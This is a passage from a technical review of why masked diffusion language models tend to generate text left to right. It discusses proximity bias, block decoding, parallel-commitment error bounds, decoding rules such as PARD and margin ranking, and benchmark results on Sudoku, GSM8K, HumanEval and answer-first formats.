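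The left-to-right habit may also be better described as a preference for positions near known text. *Early Decisions Matter* (2026) reports a proximity bias in confidence-based decoding, in which the order concentrates on adjacent positions. A normal chat starts with only the prompt on the canvas, at the left, so a system that always writes next to known text will move to the right. Kendall's tau cannot distinguish this from a preference for the left itself. In Yao's example, a run of EOS tokens filled in from right to left, which suggests that proximity explains much of the order. Fixing text at the right end of the canvas would test this better than running more ordinary prompts.

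A high tau also doesn't show that the model determined the text's content in that order. The log records when the model placed a token on the canvas, but the network predicts every open position at every step and may have given that token a high probability long before. Asaria and colleagues similarly call tau-b a description of the order, not evidence of how the model reasons.

Finally, an average over pairs is a poor guide to when any single token is committed. Suppose a system always commits the last token of a 32-token block first and then writes the other 31 from left to right. Only 31 of the 496 pairs are reversed, so tau is 0.875, higher than the 0.8 that counts as strongly sequential in the studies above. If that last token is a "yes" or "no", the system has committed its answer before any of the reasoning that precedes it in the text.

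## Why models trained on every order still lean left to right

The loss of a masked diffusion model weights every writing order equally, so the lean towards left to right must have other causes. Some of it comes from the training text, inherited weights, and how people design the decoding. But the largest part probably has nothing to do with reading direction, and a language of two tokens can show how it arises.

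### Certainty falls with distance from known text

Suppose every token is either 0 or 1. The first is equally likely to be either, and each later token equals its left neighbour with probability 0.9. This chain has no direction, because its statistics are the same when read backwards. Now give a model the first token and leave the rest blank. The next token matches the known one with probability 0.9. The one after it matches if both links hold or both break, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. At distance $d$ from the known token, the best guess is right with probability

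$$c(d) = \frac{1 + 0.8^{d}}{2}$$

This gives 0.90, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70 for the first four distances and sinks towards 0.5, a coin toss.

Confidence-first decoding first fills the blank nearest the known token. The new token then counts as known too, which raises the certainty of the blank beside it to 0.90, so the decoder fills that one next. The run proceeds strictly from left to right, with a Kendall's tau of 1, even though the language itself treats left and right the same. The table shows how the certainty of four blanks changes when the known token is in a different position.

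| Known text | Blank 1 | Blank 2 | Blank 3 | Blank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| On the right | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Between blanks 2 and 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| At both ends, the same token | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A diffusion language model fills in the blanks nearest the known tokens first. If the known token is on the right, the model writes from right to left, and if it is in the middle, the model writes in both directions. With known tokens at both ends, it fills the blanks from the ends inward. In a chat, the known text is the prompt, which is on the left, so the model tends to write from left to right.

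Real models show the same decline. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (Sun, Wen and Wang, 2025) recorded LLaDA's top probability at every blank for four sets of 100 questions. It fell steeply over the first 15 or so positions, stayed low, and rose again near the end of the canvas, where the model predicts EOS. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) had four models write strictly left to right and measured how far each position was from the leftmost blank when its top probability first reached 0.9. For 60 to 64 percent of positions, the distance was seven places or less, and 15 to 24 percent reached 0.9 only once they were the leftmost blank themselves. Less than 1.5 percent first reached it at a distance of 16.

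In those runs the known text was always on the left, so they can't show whether decoding favours positions near known text or positions further left. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by placing a single token on the empty canvas before decoding, either a quarter or three quarters of the way along, on 100 math problems. The token was a space, a full stop or the word "the", so it revealed almost nothing about the answer. Text still spread outwards from it in both directions, as well as inwards from the two ends of the canvas. The evidence is a set of heat maps without a summary statistic, but they show the pattern that the toy chain predicts, which a pure preference for the left would not produce.

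Locality also affects how well the models use information. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports tests that moved a question, with its answer blanked out, to different places in a prompt. Accuracy was highest when the relevant information was close to the blank, wherever the blank was. The paper suggests the $1/t$ factor in the loss as a possible cause. For each blank, this factor gives the most weight to nearly clean text, where both of the blank's neighbours are usually visible, so training plausibly rewards the use of neighbours most.

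Certainty depends on the kind of token as well as its distance. A comma four places ahead can be easier to predict than a noun in the next position. By Huang and colleagues' classification, trivial tokens (mostly punctuation, whitespace and common function words) made up about 42 percent of those that confidence-first decoding selected, compared with 21 percent for an autoregressive model. These tokens probably account for many of the small departures from reading order.

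### How early commitments spread errors

Nearness can also make a model generate from right to left. *Early Decisions Matter* calls the effect proximity bias and reports it in LLaDA when the model works on 256 positions without blocks and commits two tokens per step. LLaDA tends to fill the last position first, with EOS. It then predicts EOS with high confidence for the position to the left, and continues back towards the prompt. On GSM8K, EOS fills 145 of the 256 positions on average, which often leaves too little room for the solution.

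Placing end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens early makes extra computation harmful. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 46.6 percent with 32 steps to 32.1 percent with 64 and 23.3 percent with 128. With 128 steps, the model fills in two tokens per step, and EOS can take nearly all the early slots. With 32 steps, it fills in eight per step, so other tokens are also placed early and EOS takes only 99 positions.

To test how much the earliest steps determine the answer, the researchers ran LLaDA 256 times on each problem, starting each run from randomly chosen positions and continuing deterministically. They then took up to 16 runs that ended in a right answer and 16 that ended in a wrong one, froze the first 4 of the 32 steps, and resampled the rest. Of the continuations from runs that had ended right, 69 percent were right, compared with 36 percent from runs that had ended wrong. A little of this gap may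 reflect the difficulty of the problems, since a hard problem supplies few successful runs. But randomness also helped much less when introduced at step 9 or later than in the first step. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) similarly found that a near-ideal order helped most early in generation, so its method uses a learned planner only for the first half of the run.

The remedy in *Early Decisions Matter* changes which positions the system fills without changing the model. A small planner network with 5 million parameters scores 32 random candidate sets of positions for the first step, and the system uses the best one. When the system ranks positions by confidence, it also divides the model's raw score for EOS by 3 at the start and by gradually less as the run goes on. It still picks tokens from the unchanged scores. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent. In Countdown, the model must find a sequence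 of arithmetic operations that reaches a target number.

| Task | 32 steps | 32 steps with remedy | 128 steps | 128 steps with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.6 | 56.8 | 23.3 | 61.0 |
| MATH | 19.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 |
| Countdown | 42.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 48.4 |
| Sudoku | 71.2 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| Average | 44.8 | 47.6 | 37.7 | 52.8 |

The remedy brings large gains where the EOS problem was worst, but Sudoku loses four points at 32 steps. LLaDA's developers got 73.8 percent on GSM8K at the same two tokens per step just by decoding in left-to-right blocks, so the remedy recovers most of the loss, but not all. Block decoding does poorly with only 32 steps, though, averaging 27.0 over the four tasks.

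### Whether text itself has a direction

Text may also be easier to predict forwards than backwards. Under the true distribution, the chain rule gives every order the same total probability, so any advantage must come from what a network can learn. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product. Worked solutions contain many steps like this, in which each line follows from the lines above it.

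Li and colleagues attribute most of the left-to-right lean to the training text. They split texts into segments and used an autoregressive model to measure how much a segment's log probability rises when the preceding segments are added to the prompt. The rise was large for both web text and long math solutions, and in the math solutions it grew as the solution went on.

That shows the segments depend on each other, but not that the dependence has a direction. The toy chain has no direction, yet it also gets a positive score that grows along the text. With its first token as the prompt and each later token as a segment, seeing the tokens in between improves the prediction of the token at distance 2 by 0.21 bits on average, at distance 3 by 0.33 and at distance 4 by 0.41. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same text forwards and backwards and compare the losses.

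In their second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Dream on about 100,000 examples, each with several independent solutions to a problem followed by a summary, and had it write three solutions at once. They trained a control model on the same solutions in the usual sequential format. At four tokens per step, the control scored 46.5 percent on GSM8K and the new model 60.9 percent. The new model still scored 57.4 percent under ordinary confidence-first decoding, so most of the gain came from the data. The format of the training text therefore affects how well a model writes in parallel. It's less clear that the format changes the order a model would follow if left free, since the decoding rule forced the three solutions to advance together. Three attempts and a summary also work as a kind of vote. With the same token budget, a single solution scored 75.4 percent and three scored 83.6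 percent.

Synthetic tasks make the role of direction easier to isolate. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on linear regression, path-finding and Sudoku. The regression task requires inferring a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The path-finding task requires finding a route through a star-shaped graph, where planning backwards from the goal helps. The masked diffusion models failed to learn regression reliably and trained erratically on path-finding, but they beat the autoregressive models on Sudoku.

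Wang and colleagues then reversed the usual block design. Their two models write left to right inside each block and either leave the order between blocks free or remove it. Jigsaw always picks the block with the lowest average entropy next. Scatter writes the first token of every block, then the second token of every block, and so on. Jigsaw trained as stably as an autoregressive model on regression and stayed strong on Sudoku, while Scatter kept diffusion's advantage on path-finding. If the regression result carries over to ordinary language, a built-in local order makes learning easier, and developers have a reason to add one. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because these are small controlled tasks. Stable training also doesn't show which order a trained model follows.

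### Habits from autoregressive weights

Dream, converted from Qwen2.5, commits the leftmost blank more often than LLaDA, which was not converted from an autoregressive model. Hou and Kwok point to the training budgets as a reason to expect this. Qwen2.5 7B was trained to predict the next token on 18 trillion tokens. Converting the same model into Fast-dLLM v2, a block diffusion model, took 1 billion tokens of fine-tuning, which is unlikely to erase its left-to-right preference.

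*Masks Can Be Distracting* found that Dream generally did better when the relevant information was to the left of the blank, the only side an autoregressive model can use. A bias toward nearby text would not by itself favor the left.

LLaDA leans left to right without inheriting autoregressive weights, and it is hard to say how much inheritance adds to that lean in Dream. The two models also differ in their data and tuning, and in how Li and colleagues decoded them. Training one architecture on the same text, both from scratch and from autoregressive weights, would show the effect of inheritance more clearly.

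### What training in blocks adds

Block diffusion fixes the order between blocks by construction. Hou and Kwok asked whether training in blocks also prepares a model for left-to-right writing within them. Take a position with $k$ tokens before it in a block of $L'$ tokens. Left-to-right writing always presents the network with one particular pattern there, in which the $k$ earlier tokens are visible and the other $L'-k$ are blank. At masking rate $t$, this pattern has probability $(1-t)^{k}\,t^{L'-k}$, and averaging over $t$ gives

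$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^{k}\,t^{L'-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{(L'+1)\binom{L'}{k}}$$

In a block of 32 tokens, the probability that a training example masks a given position and everything after it, but nothing before it, is 3 percent at the first position, 0.1 percent at the second and the last, and about 5 in 100 billion in the middle. In full-canvas training on 1,024 tokens, the probability in the middle is about $10^{-310}$.

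A probability of 5 in 100 billion is also practically never, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks. Hou and Kwok therefore also use a less strict measure, the average share of the other positions that match the left-to-right pattern. With full-canvas training, this share is 0.5 everywhere. With training in blocks of 32, it is 0.5 in the first block, 0.75 in the second and 0.95 in the tenth. All of this increase comes from the finished blocks, which match by definition, while the share inside the current block stays at 0.5.

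The analysis explains why a block diffusion model works well when the text before a block is complete and there is no text after it, but not why the model fills the block from the left end. The toy chain explains the left-end start, because the only known text is to the left when the model starts a block.

On HumanEval, strict left-to-right order beat the best of three uncertainty-based rules by 1.9 points on SDAR, but on LLaDA it came last, 4.2 points behind. Hou and Kwok then built Parallel Autoregressive Decoding (PARD), which keeps the left-to-right order but can commit several tokens at once. It scans the blanks from the left, commits each token whose confidence clears a threshold, and stops at the first that fails. If the leftmost token fails, PARD commits it anyway. With confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.60 and 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9, an ordinary threshold rule would commit the first,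 second and fourth tokens, while PARD would commit only the first two.

The table gives average scores over six benchmarks. The last column compares PARD's speed with strict left-to-right decoding.

| Model | Confidence-first, one token per step | Strict left to right, one token per step | Confidence threshold, any position | PARD | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 62.5 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 66.3 | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
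| SDAR 8B | 70.8 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 1.5 to 3.1 times |
| LLaDA 2.1 16B | 80.4 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 1.3 to 3.6 times |

With fixed blocks, the model also has to commit to the last tokens of a block before it has generated anything to their right, even when the next few words would have settled the choice. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed boundaries with a sliding window, so the model can put off choosing uncertain tokens until it has more of the later context. This raised accuracy by 1.73 percent on average, at about the same speed.

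### Tokens committed in the same step

Suppose the next two tokens are either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Both predictions are exactly right, but if the system draws the two tokens independently in one step, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

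Better training can't fix this. Let $p$ be the true joint distribution of $n$ tokens given the text so far, $c$. Committing the tokens together means drawing them from a product of separate distributions, $q = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $q$ is from $p$, splits into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(x_i \mid c) - H(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)}_{\text{conditional total correlation}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

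where $H$ is entropy and $p_i$ is the true distribution of token $i$ alone. The last sum measures the network's own errors. It is never negative, and it is zero when every single prediction is perfect. The conditional total correlation remains whatever the network does, so it is a lower bound on the error. Here each position has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair together also has 1 bit, so the bound is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

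Each token added to the group raises the bound by the amount of information it shares with the others, so the bound never falls. If two equally likely phrases of five tokens have no token in common, the bound is 4 bits, and independent draws produce one of the real phrases only 1 time in 16. This gives designers a reason to use small blocks. In a block of four, at most four tokens can be sampled independently of each other, and every later token is conditioned on the result. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* recommends blocks of 4 or 8 tokens, partly for this reason. Smaller blocks force more of the generation order to be left to right.

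Block size is only a rough way to control this error, however, because a block of 32 tokens filled in one at a time has none. The error depends on which tokens are filled in together. The entropy of a group is at least that of its most uncertain member, so the conditional total correlation can't exceed the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one. This explains the rule in DiffusionGemma, which accepts candidates from lowest entropy to highest until the entropies of those already accepted add up to more than 0.1. The sum without the last and largest entropy is then at most 0.1, and so is the bound for that step, as long as the network's probabilities are accurate. For the two cities, the bound would be 0.69 in the same natural-log units, so the sampler accepts one of the tokens and leaves the other for a later step.

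In these experiments, committing a fixed number of tokens per step lowered scores far more than committing an adaptive number. SDAR scored 77.0 on the MBPP coding benchmark with PARD, but 57.7 when Hou and Kwok always committed the two leftmost blanks and 23.5 when they committed four. When Makarov and colleagues compared committing one token per step with committing every token above a threshold of 0.9, GSM8K scores differed by at most two points. Order made a larger difference. In their windows of 128 or 256 positions, committing only at the leftmost blank, or in an unbroken run from it, beat committing wherever confidence was highest by 3 to 46 points.

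Much of that loss comes when no blank reaches the threshold and the system has to commit its most confident prediction anyway. In a wide window, this is often an EOS far to the right, which cuts the answer short. In one published set-up, LLaDA scored 13.2 percent on GSM8K with a single block of 256 positions. Allowing EOS only at the leftmost blank raised the score to 64.5 percent, and always filling the leftmost blank raised it to 79.3 percent.

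A designer can force left-to-right order with little loss of speed on math, code, translation and summarization, the tasks that Makarov and colleagues tested. Staying at the leftmost blank kept at least 92 percent of the tokens per step across 34 combinations of model, task and window, because few tokens far ahead are certain enough to commit. The accuracy gains are much smaller when the window is no wider than the blocks used in training.

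### The argument that left to right is best

*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* explains the lean and also argues that left to right is generally the best order for masked diffusion, provided the model writes one token at a time and can't change tokens afterwards. The argument has four premises.

1. The network gives a separate distribution for each blank and no joint distribution, so committing several tokens at once is unsafe.
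2. When only one token can go in, the best choice is the position whose top token has the highest probability.
3. That probability falls with distance from the known text, which is on the left, so the leftmost blank usually has the highest.
4. Once the model has filled that blank, the next one to the right usually becomes the most certain.

The claim about separate distributions is correct, though near-certain tokens can still go in together at little cost. For the falling probabilities, Sun, Wen and Wang offer a derivation. They assume that, given all earlier tokens, the most likely next token always has the same probability $\omega_1$ and the runner-up always has $\omega_2$. They also assume that changing one token changes which token is most likely to follow it. If $\delta$ is the gap $\omega_1-\omega_2$, the top probability at distance $n$ from the prompt is at most

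$$f + (1-f)\,\delta^{n}, \qquad f = \frac{\omega_2}{1-\delta}$$

so the bound sinks towards a floor $f$. With $\omega_1 = 0.9$ and $\omega_2 = 0.1$, the gap is 0.8 and the floor is 0.5, which gives $(1+0.8^n)/2$, exactly the toy chain. The paper concedes that the assumptions are strong and hold only on average. The derivation also places all the known text on the left, so it can't support a preference for left over right when text is fixed elsewhere.

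The weakest premise is that the most probable choice is the best one, which the paper presents as an intuition. The paper also describes a case where this fails, because the highest probability on a long canvas sometimes belongs to an EOS token at the far end, and committing it fixes the length of the answer too early. Even where the premise holds, it supports confidence-first decoding, and it supports left-to-right decoding only while the two orders agree.

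Left-to-right and confidence-first decoding give different results in the paper's toy example. Of 100 sequences, 34 begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. Choosing the most likely token for both positions at once gives AB, although A′B is more common, and the paper uses this to argue against parallel writing. But writing from left to right also gives AB, since A is the more common first token, with 55 sequences, and B follows it more often than B′ does. Confidence-first decoding would start with the second position, where B appears in 69 sequences. Of those, 35 begin with A′ and 34 with A, so the result is A′B, the most common pair.

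The argument assumes that certainty falls from left to right, and JSON is a way to test that assumption. Asaria and colleagues found almost no order in how DiffusionGemma generates JSON, as we would expect if the assumption fails for text in a fixed format. But DiffusionGemma commits many tokens per step and can withdraw them, so it doesn't meet the argument's conditions. The measurement also doesn't show whether generating strictly left to right would have produced better or worse JSON.

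Sudoku is a harder case for the argument because the digits that determine a cell are in its row, column and box, and some of them are far away in the text. Huang and colleagues compared decoding rules on LLaDA with 4×4 puzzles and found that confidence-first decoding over the whole canvas beat both left-to-right blocks and random order. On GSM8K, blocks did better, scoring 77.9 percent against 59.1 percent for confidence-first. This fits the finding of Kim, Shah and colleagues that some orders pose much harder predictions than others, and it limits "generally the best" to text in which each part builds on what comes before. Huang and colleagues' heat maps show that the canvas tended to fill from its two ends towards the middle on Sudoku too, so they don't support the explanation that the model wins at Sudoku by filling in the easiest cells first.

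## When a free generation order helps and when it hurts

If a model could choose the best order for filling its canvas, it should never do worse than generating left to right, which is always one of its options, and it should sometimes do better. But real systems don't search for the best order. Most fill the easiest position first, which may not lead to a good text.

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* points out that with a perfect network, every order would produce the same distribution of texts. This remains true if the rule for picking the next position depends on the text written so far, as long as the system then draws one token at a time from the network's full distribution. Any gain or loss from order must therefore come from errors in the network's predictions or from a rule that interferes with the draw, and both turn out to matter.

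### Hard predictions and rules that avoid them

Kim, Shah and colleagues first studied the network's errors. They considered texts made of seeds, which are tokens drawn at random, and results, which are tokens computed from the seeds. Writing the seeds first and then the results is easy. But masked training also requires the network to predict hidden seeds from visible results, which can be extremely hard.

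Suppose each seed is one of five colours and each result shows whether two particular seeds differ. Recovering the colours from the results is a graph-colouring problem. If each seed has on average between about 13 and 16 neighbours known to differ from it, the results contain useful information about the colours, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. The proof relies on a conjecture from statistical physics. A masked diffusion model spends part of its training on such tasks, but training in the right order avoids them.

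The effect of order is milder in ordinary text. Kim, Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture on web text in its normal order and in fixed shuffled orders. With the same amount of compute, random shuffles gave worse predictions than reading order, and lighter shuffles fell in between. They found the same pattern when they used a single masked diffusion model to score text in different orders. Its loss was 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in a random one, which makes the average token about 8 percent more probable in reading order than in random order. Neither experiment included strict right-to-left order, so the results don't show whether reading order is also better than its reverse.

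A decoding rule can avoid hard predictions, but the usual rule, which first fills the position with the highest top probability, can choose badly when the runner-up is almost as likely. Suppose one Sudoku cell has 0.48 for a 3 and 0.47 for a 7, and another has 0.45 for a 5 and 0.10 for its runner-up. The usual rule fills the first cell. Kim, Shah and colleagues proposed ranking positions by the margin between the two most likely candidates. The margins here are 0.01 and 0.35, so their rule fills the second cell.

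The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. In Zebra puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and who owns what. The harder Sudokus require strategies that were not needed for the training puzzles.

| Puzzle | Diffusion, random order | Diffusion, highest probability | Diffusion, widest margin | Autoregressive | Autoregressive, taught the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 6.9 | 18.5 | 89.5 | 9.7 | 87.2 |
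| Harder Sudoku | 3.6 | 9.4 | 49.9 | not reported | 32.6 |
| Zebra | 76.9 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 80.3 | 91.2 |

In each row, the three diffusion columns come from the same trained network. Free ordering raised the Sudoku score by 12 points with one rule and by 83 with another. The last column shows that an autoregressive model can do nearly as well if its training data list each puzzle's cells in a sensible solving order. Sudoku requires an order suited to the particular puzzle, and the diffusion model found one without being taught it, using 6 million parameters compared with the autoregressive model's 42 million.

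These are small networks trained only on puzzles, and the numbers depend heavily on the puzzle set. In earlier work, another 6-million-parameter diffusion model solved every Sudoku using the highest-probability rule, apparently because the puzzles were easier.

DiffusionGemma is a larger example. Google DeepMind reports that the released model solved none of its test Sudokus. After fine-tuning on a public set of puzzles with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, it solved 84.4 percent, and the average number of denoising steps fell from 40.7 to 10.7. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, the base model had no specific Sudoku training.

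This result is weak evidence about the effect of order alone. The model was equally free to choose its order before fine-tuning, when it scored zero, so the training supplied the missing skill. The fine-tuned model could also revise digits, which a left-to-right model cannot do. A fair test of order would fine-tune the autoregressive Gemma 4 on the same puzzles and include a version of DiffusionGemma that cannot change a digit once it has accepted it.

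### Why free order finds fewer solutions to math and coding problems

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, looked at math and code, where the case for free order is much weaker. They asked how many problems a model can solve at all if it gets many attempts. The measure is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

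$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all failures. With four attempts and one success, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Ni and colleagues tested LLaDA, its successor LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, generating 256-token responses one token per step at a temperature of 0.6. Their free order applies only within blocks of 32 tokens. The models decode the blocks from left to right, and within each block they decode the most confident predictions first. The table gives LLaDA's results in percent.

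| Benchmark | Free order, k = 1 | Left to right, k = 1 | Free order, k = 128 | Left to right, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |

With a single attempt, free order is ahead on all four benchmarks. As the number of attempts grows, its curve flattens and the left-to-right curve overtakes it. The other two models behave similarly. Free order does not find a different set of solutions either. With 1,024 attempts per problem, LLaDA solved 35 of the 164 HumanEval problems (21.3 percent) only when writing left to right, and 1 (0.6 percent) only in free order. Ni and colleagues also varied the block size on HumanEval, and Pass@k fell steadily as larger blocks left more positions to choose from.

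A decoding rule can produce this pattern even with a perfect network. Suppose a solution consists of a connective, which is "Therefore" or "However" with equal probability, and a result. After "Therefore", the result is 12 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. After "However", 12 and 15 are equally likely. Overall, 12 has probability 0.7 and 15 has probability 0.3, so a left-to-right system writes 15 in 30 percent of its runs.

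LLaDA's standard rule draws a candidate for each blank and keeps the candidate with the higher probability. If it draws 12, it commits 12, because its probability of 0.7 is higher than the connective's 0.5. If it draws 15, it commits the connective instead and draws the result again. The model therefore has to draw 15 twice for it to appear in the output, which happens in only 9 percent of runs.

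Suppose that 12 is the right answer to 70 percent of such problems and 15 is the right answer to the rest. With one attempt, the confidence-first system solves 66 percent and the left-to-right system solves 58 percent. With eight attempts, the confidence-first system solves 86 percent and the left-to-right system solves 98 percent. Favouring likely tokens improves the result of a single attempt, but it makes unusual solutions rare, so repeated attempts are less likely to find them.

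Ni and colleagues' further tests partly fit this account. Rules that rank positions by entropy or margin, regardless of which token came up, found more solutions than the standard rule at $k = 128$ and slightly fewer at $k = 1$. They still found fewer than left-to-right order. The title of a reply, *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), attributes the problem to the standard rule rather than to free order itself.

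Completely random order fails for another reason. With 128 attempts, it reached about the same coverage as the standard rule, but its single-attempt score on GSM8K was only 43.3 percent. A random choice of position doesn't favour likely tokens, so the loss must come from the network's own errors. The network may have to predict the thirtieth token when only the first is known, and its outputs contained formulas with missing numbers and dangling operators.

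#### The postponed connectives

Ni and colleagues attribute the narrower coverage to the words that free order postpones. The rule most often skipped positions that held connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Several continuations are often possible at these words, and the network's entropy is high there. A left-to-right system has to choose one continuation when it reaches the connective, whereas a confidence-first system fills in easier tokens further on and returns when the text on both sides already determines the connective. Entropy at the connectives was much lower in free order, which Ni and colleagues call entropy degradation.

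The postponement is real, but the fall in entropy is weaker evidence than it appears. Under the chain rule, the total entropy of a text is the same in every order:

$$H(\text{connective}) + H(\text{result} \mid \text{connective}) = H(\text{result}) + H(\text{connective} \mid \text{result})$$

In the toy example, writing the result first lowers the connective's entropy from 1 bit to 0.85 but raises the result's from 0.73 to 0.88, so the total stays at 1.73 bits. No diversity is lost as long as tokens are sampled in proportion to their probabilities. In LLaDA, too, the average entropy over all tokens was about the same in both orders. The main evidence for the argument is therefore the Pass@k curves, and the connectives suggest where the reasoning paths diverge.

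Raising the temperature restores some variety, and the best temperature is higher for free order than for left-to-right order. When Ni and colleagues compared each order at its own best temperature on HumanEval, with up to 256 attempts, left-to-right order still did better. The prompt may matter more than the temperature. *LogicDiff* (2026) argues that the trap appears mainly when the prompt contains no worked examples. With examples to copy, a model tends to follow their logical order even under confidence-first decoding.

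#### JustGRPO

Coverage matters most for reinforcement learning, because training can only reward solutions that the model produces. JustGRPO, the training method in *The Flexibility Trap*, applies GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for autoregressive models. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

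To do this, the method needs the probability of each solution. If the model can write the $N$ tokens in any order, this probability is a sum over all $N!$ orders, which earlier methods approximate. JustGRPO writes from left to right during training, so the probability is a product of $N$ predictions. It calculates each one exactly by showing the network the tokens so far and leaving the rest blank. This requires a separate pass through the network for each prediction.

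JustGRPO, which trains the model to generate left to right, raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 78.6 to 89.1 percent. Ni and colleagues reran three methods that keep free order in training, with matching settings, and these reached 83.8, 84.7 and 86.9 percent. A version of JustGRPO that used one fixed random order reached 82.2 percent. These results support left-to-right order for exploration during training, but the model did not answer left to right in the tests, which used confidence-first decoding in blocks of 32.

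Training in reading order also preserved the model's ability to decode in parallel. On MBPP, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step.

Free order can still help in training. LLaDOU, which adds a trainable module for choosing positions, has a published HumanEval score of 59.1, compared with 49.4 for JustGRPO. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough.

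### When the answer has to come first

Some formats require the answer before the work that produces it. A report may open with its conclusion, or a data format may put the total before the items. An autoregressive model then has to write the answer before any reasoning. A diffusion model can leave space for the answer at the top and fill it in last.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA, Dream and the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B to solve problems with the reasoning before the answer, and then with the answer before the reasoning. Putting the answer first lowered GSM8K scores by 2 percentage points for LLaDA, 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. (The paper calls some of these losses relative, but Qwen's answer-first score of about 23 percent is consistent with a 67-point drop from its usual score near 90.) Dream also lost 11 points on a set of harder math problems.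 Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited some of its sensitivity to order from Qwen, whose weights it started from.

LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K was stable at about 55 percent in either format, which is well above Qwen's with the answer first but far below Qwen's with the reasoning first. A developer can also let an autoregressive model reason in a hidden draft and then print the answer at the top, so LLaDA's answer-first advantage matters when there is no room for a draft.

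Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems, to separate the effect of generation order from other differences. In each problem, the model must find a few numbers in a long passage and use them to compute a formula, from $X + Y + Z$ up to $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$. They ran LLaDA on the set with several decoding rules. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Points lost |
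|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8 | 29.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, strict left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | 5.9 |
| LLaDA, highest probability | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, widest margin | 74.7 | 60.0 | 14.7 |

In the second row, LLaDA decodes strictly left to right, so it has to commit to the answer before the reasoning, just as Qwen does. Yet it loses 17 points while Qwen loses 62, so most of the difference between the two models must come from something other than generation order. Comparing LLaDA with itself shows the effect of order. The standard confidence-first rule scores 10 points higher than left-to-right decoding when the answer comes first, and 5 points higher when the reasoning comes first.

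The timing of LLaDA's answers suggests that a free generation order has a real but limited effect. Under the confidence-first rule, LLaDA finished filling in the answer at step 10 on average for the simplest formula, step 63 for $(X + Y) \times Z$ and step 203 of 256 for the hardest. Under strict left-to-right decoding, it always finished between steps 10 and 14. When LLaDA has low confidence in a hard answer, the confidence-first rule delays that answer until more of the reasoning is in place.

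The delay depends on the answer looking harder than the reasoning. For $X + Y - Z$, finding the numbers and combining them are about equally easy. LLaDA committed the answer at around step 13, and its accuracy stalled near 55 percent. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) is about this kind of failure, in which the order of commitment lowers accuracy. Committing the answer late does not guarantee that it is correct, either. LLaDA did so on the 109 hardest problems and got only 1 right.

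A longer canvas also weakens the effect. On the same task, LLaDA's provisional predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps when the canvas had 64 positions, but this took up to 87 steps when it had 256.

Google DeepMind gives a worked case for DiffusionGemma. With hidden reasoning switched off, the prompt asked for the value of $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$, answer first. The calculation is

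$$7 \times (\sqrt{121} - 3) - 81 = 7 \times 8 - 81 = -25$$

Gemma 4 first answered −1, worked through the problem, arrived at −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but it changed its answer to −15 at the next step and then settled on −25, all within five steps and while its reasoning was still forming. Its final text had the correct answer at the top.

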